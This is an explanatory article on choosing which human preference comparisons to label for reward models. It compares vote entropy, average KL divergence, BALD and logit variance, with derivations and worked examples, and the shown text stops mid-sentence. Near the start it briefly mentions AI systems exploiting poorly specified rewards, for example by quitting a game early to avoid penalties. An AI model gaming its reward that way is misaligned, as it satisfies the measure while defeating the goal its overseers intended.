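# Which measure of committee disagreement best selects human preference comparisons for reward models

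## How a committee of reward models chooses what to ask people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Language model developers use it widely, and researchers have also used it to train simulated robots and game-playing agents.

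Every comparison takes a person's time, so it matters which comparisons people see. One way to choose them is query by committee, a technique from 1992. Researchers train several models on the same task and ask people about the cases on which the models disagree. For reward models, they can measure that disagreement by counting the models' votes, comparing their probabilities or taking the variance of their raw scores. These measures can rank the same comparisons differently, so the choice of measure affects which comparisons people label and perhaps how many labels a good reward model needs.

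### Why preference labels are scarce

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it is to write a formula for that number in settings such as household robotics or city driving. Systems also exploit formulas that don't capture the intended goal, for example by quitting a game early to avoid negative rewards. Learning the reward from human judgements avoids the need to write a formula. Comparisons are convenient because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

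The time and money needed for a comparison depend on the material. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Text takes longer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models for language, reports between 10 seconds and five minutes per pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate of $1.30 to $1.55 per label, calculated by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill by the number of examples it yielded. Lambert gives about $500,000 over six weeks as an example of a smaller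 contract with a labeling vendor, and expects the buyer to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

Each comparison the buyer pays for yields a noisy binary answer. Labellers typically agree with one another on 60% to 75% of such comparisons, according to *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024).

A language model can supply labels far more cheaply. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic example at one to two cents, including the text itself. On helpfulness tasks, models trained on synthetic data did as well as or better than models trained on human data at every budget where the researchers tested both, as judged by another language model. This weakens the case for paying people to label ordinary chat responses. The case is stronger where no trustworthy substitute judge exists. *ActiveUltraFeedback*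 (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) identifies expert fields and settings with little data as the places where the cost of labels is the greatest problem.

### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model assigns a number r(y) to each response y to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability that a person prefers response y1 to response y2:

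p = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the model so that the responses people preferred receive higher rewards than the ones they rejected. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss for that comparison is

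loss = −log sigmoid(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

and training minimises its average over all labelled comparisons. A model that gave the person's actual choice a probability of 0.95 incurs a loss of 0.05. A model that gave it 0.05 incurs a loss of 3.0, so confident mistakes count for a great deal. Christiano and colleagues softened this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people slip even when one clip is plainly better.

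The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that adding the same amount to every reward therefore leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged, and the same holds for a constant added to all the rewards for one prompt. Suppose one model gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 102 and 101. Their raw rewards are far apart, but both models predict the same probability that a person will prefer the first response. Any sensible measure of disagreement must therefore start from the reward difference. Multiplying the rewards does change the prediction, since doubling rewards of 2 and 1 raises that probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

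### The selection loop

A committee consists of K reward models trained on the same task. It is meant to show which reward functions are still consistent with the labels collected so far. The members' predictions should agree where those labels determine the answer and vary elsewhere.

Committee members trained identically would be identical, so researchers vary the training. Christiano and colleagues train each member on its own random resample of the labelled comparisons. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) attaches 20 small networks to one shared language model, starts each from different random weights, and penalises each for moving away from its starting weights. Melo and colleagues also train small networks on top of a frozen language model, because fine-tuning billions of parameters several times would take too much compute.

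The selection loop then runs as follows:

1. Train the committee on the comparisons that people have labelled so far.
2. Score each comparison in a pool of unlabelled ones. The formula for the score is the acquisition rule.
3. Send the comparisons with the highest scores to people.
4. Add their answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

In each round of their experiments in *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) drew 500 prompts with ten responses each. Ten responses make 45 possible pairs, so each round offered 22,500 comparisons. They sampled 20,000 of these at random as candidates for the acquisition rules to choose among. They tried batches of 125 to 1,000 labels, so even the largest batch covered only 5% of the candidates.

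Researchers use batches because labellers work in parallel and retraining after every answer would be slow. But the scores do not change until the committee retrains, so the top of the list can fill up with near-duplicates. Melo and colleagues found this problem when they scored each comparison separately.

The pool need not be fixed. Melikidze and colleagues start the loop by having 30 language models write new responses to each prompt. Disagreement is not a useful guide at first, when the committee's weights are random. Singhal and colleagues collect labels for 1,024 prompts before using disagreement to decide what to ask.

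Four quantities describe what the committee predicts about a single comparison. Member k's reward difference, or logit, is Δ_k = r_k(y1) − r_k(y2). Its predicted preference is p_k = sigmoid(Δ_k), the probability that a person prefers the first response. The mean of p_k over the committee is p̄. The vote share v is the fraction of members that favour the first response by any margin (Δ_k > 0).

Suppose the four members of a committee predict reward differences of 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Their predicted preferences are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.38, so the mean is p̄ = 0.65. Three of the four members favour the first response, so v = 0.75.

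### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p it is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is highest for an even split, where h(0.5) = 0.693 nats, and falls to h(0.9) = 0.325 nats when people choose the first response nine times out of ten. Changing the base of the logarithm changes the unit but not the ranking of comparisons. In the Stanford course slides *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, Truong uses base-10 logarithms and so gives 0.30 for an even split.

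The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two yes-or-no predictions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. The order of p and q matters, since the divergence is 0.368 nats for p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 but 0.511 nats for p = 0.5 and q = 0.9.

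### Two kinds of uncertainty

Two comparisons can have the same mean committee prediction, p̄ = 0.5, even if the members agree on one and disagree on the other. In the first, the toss-up, every member predicts 0.5. In the second, the split, half the members predict 0.05 and half predict 0.95. The entropy of p̄ is 0.693 nats in both cases, so a rule that ranks comparisons by h(p̄) alone would rank them equally.

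The two cases deserve different treatment. In the toss-up, the members all predict that people will divide evenly, perhaps because the responses are equally good, so another label would give no reason to trust one member over another. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from people's own inconsistency or indifference, and more labels do not reduce it. In the split, every member makes a confident prediction, and half of them must be badly wrong. A single answer favours one half of the committee over the other by 19 to 1 (0.95 against 0.05). This uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from a shortage of data, so more labels reduce it.

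The two cases differ in the average entropy of the members' own predictions, which is 0.693 nats in the toss-up and 0.199 in the split. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain that a rule that ignores this average can repeatedly select points near the decision boundary or in noisy regions, where the model may already predict with high confidence that the outcome is random. Labellers disagree on a quarter or more of comparisons, so preference data contain many such points.

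In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than in the example. Early in training, a committee may predict values near 0.5 everywhere simply because its reward differences are still small. Singhal and colleagues treat the average of the members' entropies as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and discard pairs for which it exceeds 0.6 nats. A single prediction's entropy exceeds that level when the prediction lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. Their filter removed many pairs just after they switched it on, but only five to ten per round by about round 30. Aleatoric uncertainty should not shrink as labels arrive, so some of the pairs removed early on were probably ones the committee had not yet learned to predict, although the language model that wrote the responses was also changing over the same period.

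### The four scores

In this notation, the acquisition rules that measure disagreement are short:

- Vote entropy is h(v).
- Average KL divergence is the mean of KL(p_k‖p̄) over the committee.
- BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, is h(p̄) minus the mean of h(p_k) over the committee.
- Logit variance is the variance of Δ_k over the committee.

### How researchers measure success

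An acquisition rule is useful if it produces a better reward model from the same number of labels, or an equally good one from fewer. Researchers plot the model's quality against the number of labels and compare the curve with the one for randomly chosen comparisons, though they define quality in different ways.

The most direct measure, used by Melo and colleagues, is the test log-likelihood, the average log probability that the reward model gives to the actual choices in comparisons it did not train on. It is higher when the model's probabilities match how often people make each choice, and lower when the model is overconfident. Accuracy is cruder, since it counts only how often the preferred response received the higher reward.

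Ranking correlation measures how well a reward model orders more than two responses. Shen and colleagues take 500 responses to each test prompt and compute Spearman's correlation between their order under the learned rewards and their order under a trusted reference. They also report the best-of-N reward, which is the reference's score for the response with the highest learned reward out of N = 500. This depends only on the top of the ranking, so a model can do well on it while ordering mediocre responses badly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports both best-of-N and accuracy.

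The most practical but least direct measure is the performance of the policy, the AI system trained on the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues score their agents on the task's true reward. Singhal and colleagues report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. These results depend partly on how the policy was trained, so they are weaker evidence about the acquisition rule. Win rates also depend on the judge. When Singhal and colleagues used two judges to rank four training methods at nine checkpoints, the rank correlation between the two judges ranged from 0.4 to 1.0.

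Two methods that use the same number of labels can differ in cost, because selecting comparisons takes GPU time. In their main experiment, Singhal and colleagues needed 81,800 labels where a baseline without selection used 192,000, but they used about 160 hours of GPU time compared with the baseline's 67. The extra GPU time is well worth its cost if human labels cost a dollar or more each, but the saving is much smaller at two cents each.

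Many experiments replace people with a simulated labeller, often a known reward function or a strong reward model, that always prefers the response with the higher reward. This makes large experiments practical, but it also removes the inconsistency that makes aleatoric uncertainty a problem, so wasting labels on toss-ups hurts a selection rule's results less than it would with people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a labeller of this kind in its main experiments, on simulated control tasks. But in a separate test with crowdsourced human preferences, no method reached a good log-likelihood, and none did better with active selection than with random selection.

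## Vote entropy: counting which response each member prefers

Vote entropy depends only on which of the two responses each committee member gives the higher reward. The idea comes from work on simpler problems, in which every question has one correct answer and the learner tries to find the rule that produces those answers.

### From splitting the possibilities to counting votes

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) starts from the version space, the set of all rules that agree with every answer so far. A new question divides these rules into those that predict "yes" and those that predict "no", and the answer eliminates one group. The best question divides the version space in half, because either answer then eliminates half of the remaining rules, which yields one bit of information.

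In their first example, a learner has to find a hidden number between 0 and 1 by guessing numbers and hearing whether each is too high or too low. The version space is the interval where the hidden number could still lie. A learner who always guesses the midpoint shrinks this interval to 1/1,024 of its original length in ten guesses. A learner who guesses ten random numbers, many of which fall outside the remaining interval, shrinks it only to a sixth on average.

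For most models, nobody can calculate how a question divides the version space. Seung and colleagues therefore draw an even number of rules at random from the version space and look for a question that splits this committee evenly. The larger the committee, the closer the question comes to halving the version space. In the guessing game and in the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, the error fell exponentially with the number of questions chosen this way, but only as an inverse power with random questions.

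A version space is of little use when the models predict probabilities, because almost any such model remains possible after any set of answers. The answers only make some models more likely than others. Dagan and Engelson (1995), in *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*, extended the method to these models and tested it on labelling words by part of speech. They drew committee members at random, favouring models that fit the data well, and used the entropy of their votes to choose which examples to label. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared several versions of the method and explained why they counted votes instead of using the members' probabilities.

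Their explanation uses a machine that flips coins of different colours, and the learner must predict heads or tails for each colour. For red coins, four committee members put the chance of heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. Each member is unsure about any single flip, but all four predict heads, and more red flips would probably not change that prediction. For blue coins, the estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, so the vote is tied and more flips could settle it. The average entropy of the members' probabilities is almost the same for both colours (0.98 bits for red and 0.99 for blue), but vote entropy is zero for red and maximal for blue.

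This argument assumes the learner only needs to predict the likelier outcome. A reward model also needs to get the size of the reward difference roughly right. If one member puts the difference at 0.1 and another at 6, they predict that the first response is preferred with probability 0.52 and 0.998, respectively. Both vote for the first response, so vote entropy treats them as agreeing completely.

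### Calculating the score

Vote entropy puts the vote share v into the entropy formula:

h(v) = −v ln v − (1 − v) ln(1 − v).

Suppose five members predict reward differences of 1.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6.

1. Four of the five differences are positive, so v = 4/5 = 0.8.
2. The first term is −0.8 × ln 0.8 = 0.1785.
3. The second term is −0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.3219.
4. The vote entropy is their sum, 0.5004 nats.

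Argamon-Engelson and Dagan also divide by the largest possible value, which is ln 2 for two options, so the score runs from 0 to 1. This changes 0.5004 to 0.722 without affecting the ranking.

The score stays at 0.5004 if the last member's difference changes from −0.6 to −6, but rises to 0.673 if the fourth member's changes from 0.2 to −0.2, because that member then votes for the other response.

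### Vote variance gives the same ranking

Some papers report the variance of the votes instead. If a vote for the first response counts as 1 and a vote for the second as 0, the variance is v(1 − v). A committee of five can produce these scores:

| Votes | Vote entropy (nats) | Vote variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| 3–2 | 0.673 | 0.24 |

Each formula gives the same value for v and 1 − v, and rises as v approaches 0.5. The comparison with the more even vote therefore always scores higher on both, whatever the size of the committee. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use v(1 − v) in their tests on simulated control tasks, call it "disagreement" and credit it to Christiano and colleagues. Because the two scores pick the same comparisons, their results are also evidence about vote entropy.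 The word "variance" alone does not identify the rule, because other papers use it for the variance of the members' probabilities or of their reward differences.

Vote entropy and vote variance are equivalent only for ranking. Dagan and Engelson instead selected each example with a probability proportional to its vote entropy. Under that scheme, an example that splits a committee of five 4–1 is 74% as likely to be selected as one that splits it 3–2. With vote variance, it would be 67% as likely.

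The equivalence also fails when members choose among more than two responses, as in Singhal and colleagues' work. Suppose 20 members vote on three responses, and compare a 10–10–0 split with a 14–3–3 split. Entropy is higher for the second (0.82 against 0.69 nats), but the natural extension of vote variance, the sum of v(1 − v) over the responses, is higher for the first (0.50 against 0.47).

### Small committees produce many ties

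A committee of K members can produce only floor(K/2) + 1 different scores. That makes two scores for three members, three for five members and eleven for twenty.

A committee of five would sort the 20,000 candidates in each round of Shen and colleagues' experiments into three groups, with votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. If 2,000 candidates split the committee 3–2, they would all tie for first place, and the tie-break would determine which of them went into a batch of 500 for people to label. Breaking ties at random gives a random sample of the tied comparisons. A sorting routine that keeps tied items in their original order would take whichever came first in the file, and these might all concern the same few prompts. Later in training, fewer than 500 comparisons may split the committee at all, and the rest of the batch would then be unanimous comparisons chosen by the tie-break. Larger committees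 reduce the problem but do not remove it. Singhal and colleagues found that at least a tenth of prompts received a unanimous vote even with 20 members choosing among 20 responses.

*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) describes a problem in which the tie-break determines whether the learner succeeds. The learner must locate two hidden numbers, and each question concerns only one of them. The best questions about the two numbers always tie, at one bit each. A learner that resolves every tie in favour of the first number locates that number ever more precisely but learns nothing about the second, so its error never falls below a fixed level.

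Small committees also make the score noisy. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan treat the vote share as an estimate of how a much larger population of plausible models would vote. If 10% of that population favours the second response, five members drawn at random will still be unanimous 59% of the time, giving the comparison a score of zero.

Even so, a committee of two worked about as well as larger ones in their experiments. One likely reason is that they drew a new pair of models for every example, so when one pair missed an example, another pair could still select a similar one later. A committee of reward models usually stays fixed while it scores the whole pool, so a chance agreement among its members affects every similar comparison in that round. This is a reason to use more than a handful of members.

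### What the 1997 theorem proves

Researchers often justify query by committee with a theorem from Freund and colleagues, who had announced an early version in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (1992). The theorem covers a committee of two. Unlabelled examples arrive one at a time, and for each one the algorithm draws two rules at random from the version space. It queries the label if the rules disagree and discards the example otherwise. When a share v of the version space classifies an example as "yes", the two rules disagree with probability 2v(1 − v), which is twice the vote variance. The algorithm stops after enough consecutive agreements.

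The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The true rule belongs to the class of rules under consideration, and every label is correct.
- Nature draws the true rule from a probability distribution that the learner knows, and the algorithm draws its two rules from the same distribution, restricted to the version space.
- The class has a finite VC dimension d. This is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible combination.
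- Each label the algorithm requests is expected to yield more than some fixed amount of information, g bits.

Under these assumptions, with probability greater than 1 − δ, the algorithm reaches an error below ε and requests fewer than

n₀ = (10(d + 1)/g) × ln(4m₀/δ)

labels. Here m₀ is a limit on the number of unlabelled examples it examines, and it grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. The number of labels therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

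The proof uses the fact that the labels of m random examples together contain at most about (d + 1) log₂(em/d) bits of information, so each further random example adds less and less. Each label the algorithm requests adds at least g bits on average, so the requests must become rarer as the stream goes on. The stopping rule works because, as far as the learner can tell, the true rule is itself a random draw from the version space. Two drawn rules therefore disagree with each other as often as one of them disagrees with the truth, and a long run of agreements means that the error is small.

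The constants are large. For d = 10, g = 0.67, an error of 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 3,700 labels and 83 million unlabelled examples. Halving the error to 0.5% adds only about 130 labels, whereas with random examples it would roughly double the number of labels needed. The theorem is thus more useful for showing how fast the error falls than for planning a labelling budget.

Freund and colleagues had to show separately that g stays above zero for particular classes of rules. They did so for perceptrons, assuming that the examples and the possible rules are spread fairly evenly and that a first round of random labels has narrowed the possibilities. Some reward models make decisions the same way a perceptron does. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the common practice of training only a new linear layer on top of a language model's existing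 features. Such a reward model scores the first response higher when a weighted sum of the feature differences is positive.

### Why human preferences break its assumptions

Of the theorem's assumptions, the one that labels are correct fails most clearly. Each answer permanently removes every rule that contradicts it, so a single mistaken answer removes the true rule. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is only 12%. Contradictory answers can also remove every rule. Freund and colleagues call the assumption of noiseless labels their main restriction and leave the noisy case open, but suggest that larger committees and more refined definitions of disagreement might help.

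There may also be no single true rule for the committee to learn. If 60% of annotators prefer the first response and 40% the second, no rule with a fixed answer describes them all. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a set of reward functions whose votes split in the same proportions as the annotators. A 60–40 split can then be the correct final result, but vote entropy would keep selecting that comparison even though more labels would not change the vote. Vote entropy therefore makes sense only for a committee whose disagreement is supposed to disappear as data accumulate.

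Committees of reward models are not random draws from the plausible models either. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan could approximate such draws because their tagger's parameters were simple frequencies, with well-known formulas for their uncertainty. Neural networks have no comparable formulas. Shin and colleagues instead start each network from different random weights and report that this produces a diverse set of reward functions. But even in a diverse committee, the share of networks that favour a response need not match the probability that it is better. If all the networks have learned the same mistake, they vote unanimously and the comparison scores zero. The theorem still holds when the assumed distribution is somewhat wrong, although it then requires a few more labels, but only if that distribution does not understate the probability of any set of rules by more than a fixed factor.

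The theorem also covers a different selection loop, one that filters a random stream, so the examples selected still reflect how common each kind is. Taking the highest-scoring comparisons from a pool can concentrate the labels on a few unusual ones. In Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's tagging experiments, the choice of loop made little difference to the number of labels needed, even when they took the top five examples out of every 1,000.

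For reward models, then, the theorem is a reason to try vote entropy rather than a guarantee that it will save labels.

### The case for counting votes

The best argument for vote entropy is that it does not depend on the scale of each member's rewards. Multiplying a member's rewards by ten, or changing them in any other way that keeps the responses in the same order, leaves its votes unchanged. Reward scales can easily differ within a committee, because a member that already ranks a training pair correctly can reduce its loss further just by enlarging the difference between the two rewards. Longer training can therefore produce larger rewards and more extreme probabilities without improving the ranking. A member with larger rewards would count for more than the others in a score based on raw reward differences.

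Vote entropy counts only which response each member prefers, so those preferences must be informative, but the members' probabilities need not be calibrated. A member that predicts 0.99 when 0.7 would be accurate casts the same vote as if it had predicted 0.7.

The tagging experiments show that counting votes can be enough to select useful examples. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan reached 92.6% accuracy with 18,000 to 25,000 labelled words, while training on the text in order took 98,000. The votes also tended to split more on words that the tagger got wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, vote entropy averaged 0.66 for those words and 0.25 for words that it got right. Part-of-speech tagging is an easier case than human preference, though, because most words in a sentence have one correct label.

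Argamon-Engelson and Dagan cite a 1998 study of text classification by McCallum and Nigam, in which selecting documents by vote entropy gave worse results than training on all of them. They suspect that the committee kept choosing unusual documents that had little relevance to the rest. A pool of varied prompts could cause the same problem for a reward model.

A drawback of ignoring confidence is that a committee split between reward differences of +0.01 and −0.01 scores as highly as one split between +5 and −5. McCallum and Nigam had used average KL divergence, which accounts for the members' probabilities, but Argamon-Engelson and Dagan thought it unclear whether this had any advantage over simply counting votes.

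## Average KL divergence and BALD: two names for one score

Vote entropy does not account for how confident each committee member is, and researchers have derived two scores that do. McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, measured how far each member's probabilities lie from the committee's average. In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues introduced BALD, which measures how much a person's answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. The two formulas always give the same number when all committee members count equally.

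### Measuring distance from the committee's mean

Nigam (2001), in *Using Unlabeled Data to Improve Text Classification*, proposes average KL divergence as an improvement on vote entropy:

(1/K) Σ KL(p_k‖p̄).

The table applies this to the five-member committee from the vote entropy example, whose reward differences are 1.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6. The last column gives the entropy of each member's own prediction, which is used to compute BALD.

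| Δ_k | p_k | KL(p_k‖p̄) | h(p_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.858 | 0.1449 | 0.4083 |
| 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.0205 | 0.6013 |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.0005 | 0.6735 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.0086 | 0.6882 |
| −0.6 | 0.354 | 0.1378 | 0.6501 |
| Mean | 0.614 | 0.0625 | 0.6043 |

The first and last members lie furthest from the mean and contribute about 90% of the score. If the last member's reward difference changes from −0.6 to −6, the score rises from 0.062 to 0.212 nats, while vote entropy stays at 0.500. If the fourth member's difference changes from 0.2 to −0.2 instead, vote entropy rises to 0.673, but average KL divergence rises only to 0.071.

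McCallum and Nigam reported that their improved method needed less than two-thirds as many labelled documents as earlier versions of query by committee. The score was only one part of that method. Nigam's thesis describes an experiment on posts from five computing newsgroups, with a committee of three. To reach 51% accuracy, the classifier needed 59 labelled posts when they were chosen at random, 40 when they were chosen for the most disagreement, and 30 when Nigam multiplied each post's disagreement by a measure of its similarity to the other posts. This weighting counteracts the tendency to pick unusual posts, and the first posts it selected were usually lists of frequently asked questions. The experiment did not test vote entropy, so it supports using disagreement but not preferring average KL divergence to vote entropy.

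A score that uses probabilities also needs those probabilities to be informative. Nigam used naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies that estimates probabilities poorly, but defended the score by arguing that the classifier's outputs still tracked confidence to some degree.

### From uncertain parameters to uncertain answers

Houlsby and colleagues start from a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over its parameters θ instead of a single best estimate. The distribution that remains after the learner has seen the labels D is the posterior. Its entropy measures how much the labels leave undecided, so the best comparison x is the one whose answer y should reduce that entropy most:

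H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, x, D].

Here E_y is an average over the two possible answers, weighted by how probable the learner considers each.

This quantity is hard to calculate directly. The entropy of a distribution over many parameters is difficult to estimate, and the learner would have to update its posterior for both possible answers to each candidate. Shen and colleagues used 20,000 candidates per round, so choosing one batch would take 40,000 updates.

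A rearrangement avoids both problems. Leaving out D and x, which stay fixed, it has four steps:

1. The expected reduction is H(θ) − H(θ|y), the mutual information between the parameters and the answer.
2. The entropy of θ and y together splits in two ways: H(θ, y) = H(y) + H(θ|y) = H(θ) + H(y|θ).
3. Therefore H(θ) − H(θ|y) = H(y) − H(y|θ).
4. With K equally weighted committee members in place of the posterior, H(y) is the entropy of the mean prediction and H(y|θ) is the mean entropy of the members' predictions.

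The score is then

BALD = h(p̄) − (1/K) Σ h(p_k).

Every term now concerns a yes-or-no answer, and the committee only has to predict each comparison once.

Both sides of step 3 agree for the split committee from the first section, which has half its members at 0.05 and half at 0.95. Before the answer, the two halves are equally credible, so the entropy over which half is right is 0.693 nats. Either answer lowers it to 0.199, a reduction of 0.495, which matches the result of the rearranged formula. The toss-up has a score of zero. The score can't exceed ln 2 nats, or one bit, because that is the most information a yes-or-no answer can carry.

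Houlsby and colleagues intended BALD for preference learning as well as classification. They modelled preferences with a Gaussian process, a distribution over possible reward functions, and let the predicted answer depend only on the difference between two items' values, which turns a comparison into a yes-or-no classification problem. They tested BALD on three artificial classification problems, eight standard classification datasets and three preference tasks that they built from regression data. BALD was the best method or among the best on all of them. Choosing examples by a committee's votes usually needed only a few more labels, but did badly on an artificial problem with a block of noisy points at the decision boundary. BALD sometimes did poorly on the first few labels, and the researchers suggest choosing those examples at random.

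The derivation has two limits. It covers only the next question, so the score doesn't guard against the near-duplicates that Melo and colleagues found in batches of text comparisons. It also counts information about every parameter as equally useful, even if the parameter doesn't affect the predictions that matter. Houlsby and colleagues give a modified formula that averages over parameters of no interest. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) makes a related distinction between the information in a person's response and how much a learner improves from it. These can differ when the learner's update is only approximate, as when a neural network is retrained.

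### Proof that the scores are equal

The proof starts by expanding the KL divergence for one member:

KL(p_k‖p̄) = −h(p_k) − p_k ln p̄ − (1 − p_k) ln(1 − p̄).

Now take the mean over the committee. The first term becomes minus the mean entropy. In the other two, p̄ is the same for every member and the mean of p_k is p̄, so together they become −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄), which is h(p̄). Hence

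(1/K) Σ KL(p_k‖p̄) = h(p̄) − (1/K) Σ h(p_k).

In the committee of five, h(p̄) is 0.6667 and the mean entropy is 0.6043. The difference is 0.0624, which matches the mean of the KL column apart from rounding.

Statisticians call this quantity the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as does Nigam. Researchers in different fields have proved the identity separately. *Active learning with RESSPECT* (2020), on choosing astronomical objects to observe, derives average KL divergence from BALD for any finite sample of models. *DISCO* (2025), on evaluating models with fewer test examples, proves the identity for equally weighted models. The software library scikit-activeml offers the score under the older name in *Query-by-Committee (QBC) with Kullback-Leibler Divergence*.

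Average KL divergence and BALD give the same score when p̄ is the plain mean, although *Bayesian Active Learning By Distribution Disagreement* (Werner and Schmidt-Thieme, 2025) presents average KL divergence as a new alternative to BALD for models that predict a number. BALD subtracts one entropy from another, whereas KL divergence measures the distance between distributions directly. The two calculations can differ for a single member. The fourth member in the table has a KL divergence of 0.0086, but h(p̄) minus its own entropy is −0.0215. These differences cancel when summed over the committee.

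Average KL divergence and BALD pick the same comparisons for a given committee of equally weighted reward models. If one outperforms the other in an experiment, something other than the selection rule must have differed.

### Variants that choose different comparisons

One such change swaps the arguments of the KL divergence, so the score averages KL(p̄‖p_k) over the members. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (Steck and Jaakkola, 2013) shows that this reversed version measures variability among the members but not information gain. It also has no upper limit, because a member that gives almost no probability to an answer that is plausible under the others can raise the score indefinitely. The ordinary version is bounded because p̄ includes a share of each member's prediction, which keeps every KL(p_k‖p̄) at or below ln K.

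Suppose nine members of a committee of ten predict 0.5 and the tenth confidently favours the second response:

| Tenth member's Δ | Average KL (BALD) | Reversed KL | KL between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.060 | 0.162 | 0.222 |
| −15 | 0.064 | 0.611 | 0.675 |
| −30 | 0.064 | 1.286 | 1.350 |

Reward differences of −15 and −30 both mean near certainty, so BALD hardly changes between them, while the reversed score doubles. With the reversed score, a single member whose rewards have grown too large could therefore determine which comparisons people label.

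The last column averages the KL divergence over all ordered pairs of members. Steck and Jaakkola prove that this average equals the sum of the other two columns, so it has no upper limit either. They proposed it for learning gene networks, where one experiment reveals many variables at once. Measuring information gain properly in that setting can require a committee that grows exponentially with the number of independent parts of the network, while the pairwise score works with as few as two members. The pairwise score loses this advantage on preference comparisons because each comparison reveals only one yes-or-no answer.

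Werner and Schmidt-Thieme use a version that takes less computation because it compares each member only with the next one in the list. This is reasonable when the program draws new members at random for each calculation, but in a fixed committee the order of the members would affect the score. For example, predictions of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 would score three times as high as the same predictions in the order 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1.

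The identity also holds for unequal weights, which Steck and Jaakkola's version allows, as long as the mean prediction and the average over members use the same weights. Measuring the members' divergence from some other prediction q adds KL(p̄‖q) to the score. This can happen when someone averages the reward differences and then converts the result to a probability. For two members with reward differences of 0 and 8, BALD is 0.214 nats. The average KL divergence from the sigmoid of their mean difference is 0.671 nats, and most of that comes from the added term rather than from disagreement about the answer.

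Programs often keep probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This smoothing barely changes BALD and matters mainly for the variants with no upper limit. In the example with one dissenter, a minimum probability of one in a million would cap the reversed score at about 0.56, and a minimum of one in a trillion would cap it at about 1.18. The ranking would then depend partly on an arbitrary constant in the code.

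The approximation to the posterior probably matters more than any of these details. Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information a learner loses by choosing its next question with an approximate score. On a cancer dataset, their shortcut for evaluating the formula lost 0.16% of the information available from the best question. Approximating the posterior lost about 7.5% with expectation propagation, a standard method, and about 42% with the cruder Laplace approximation. A committee of neural networks also approximates the posterior, so two laboratories that use BALD but build their committees differently may choose quite different comparisons.

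### How comparing an item with itself can look like the best question

BALD subtracts the members' own entropies, which prevents a failure that *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found in volume removal, a popular method for choosing which questions a robot asks people. Volume removal picks the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of the possible reward functions. When people answer imperfectly, an answer only reduces a reward function's weight, and the method maximises the total weight removed.

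For two options, the score that their program estimates from a sample of reward functions simplifies to

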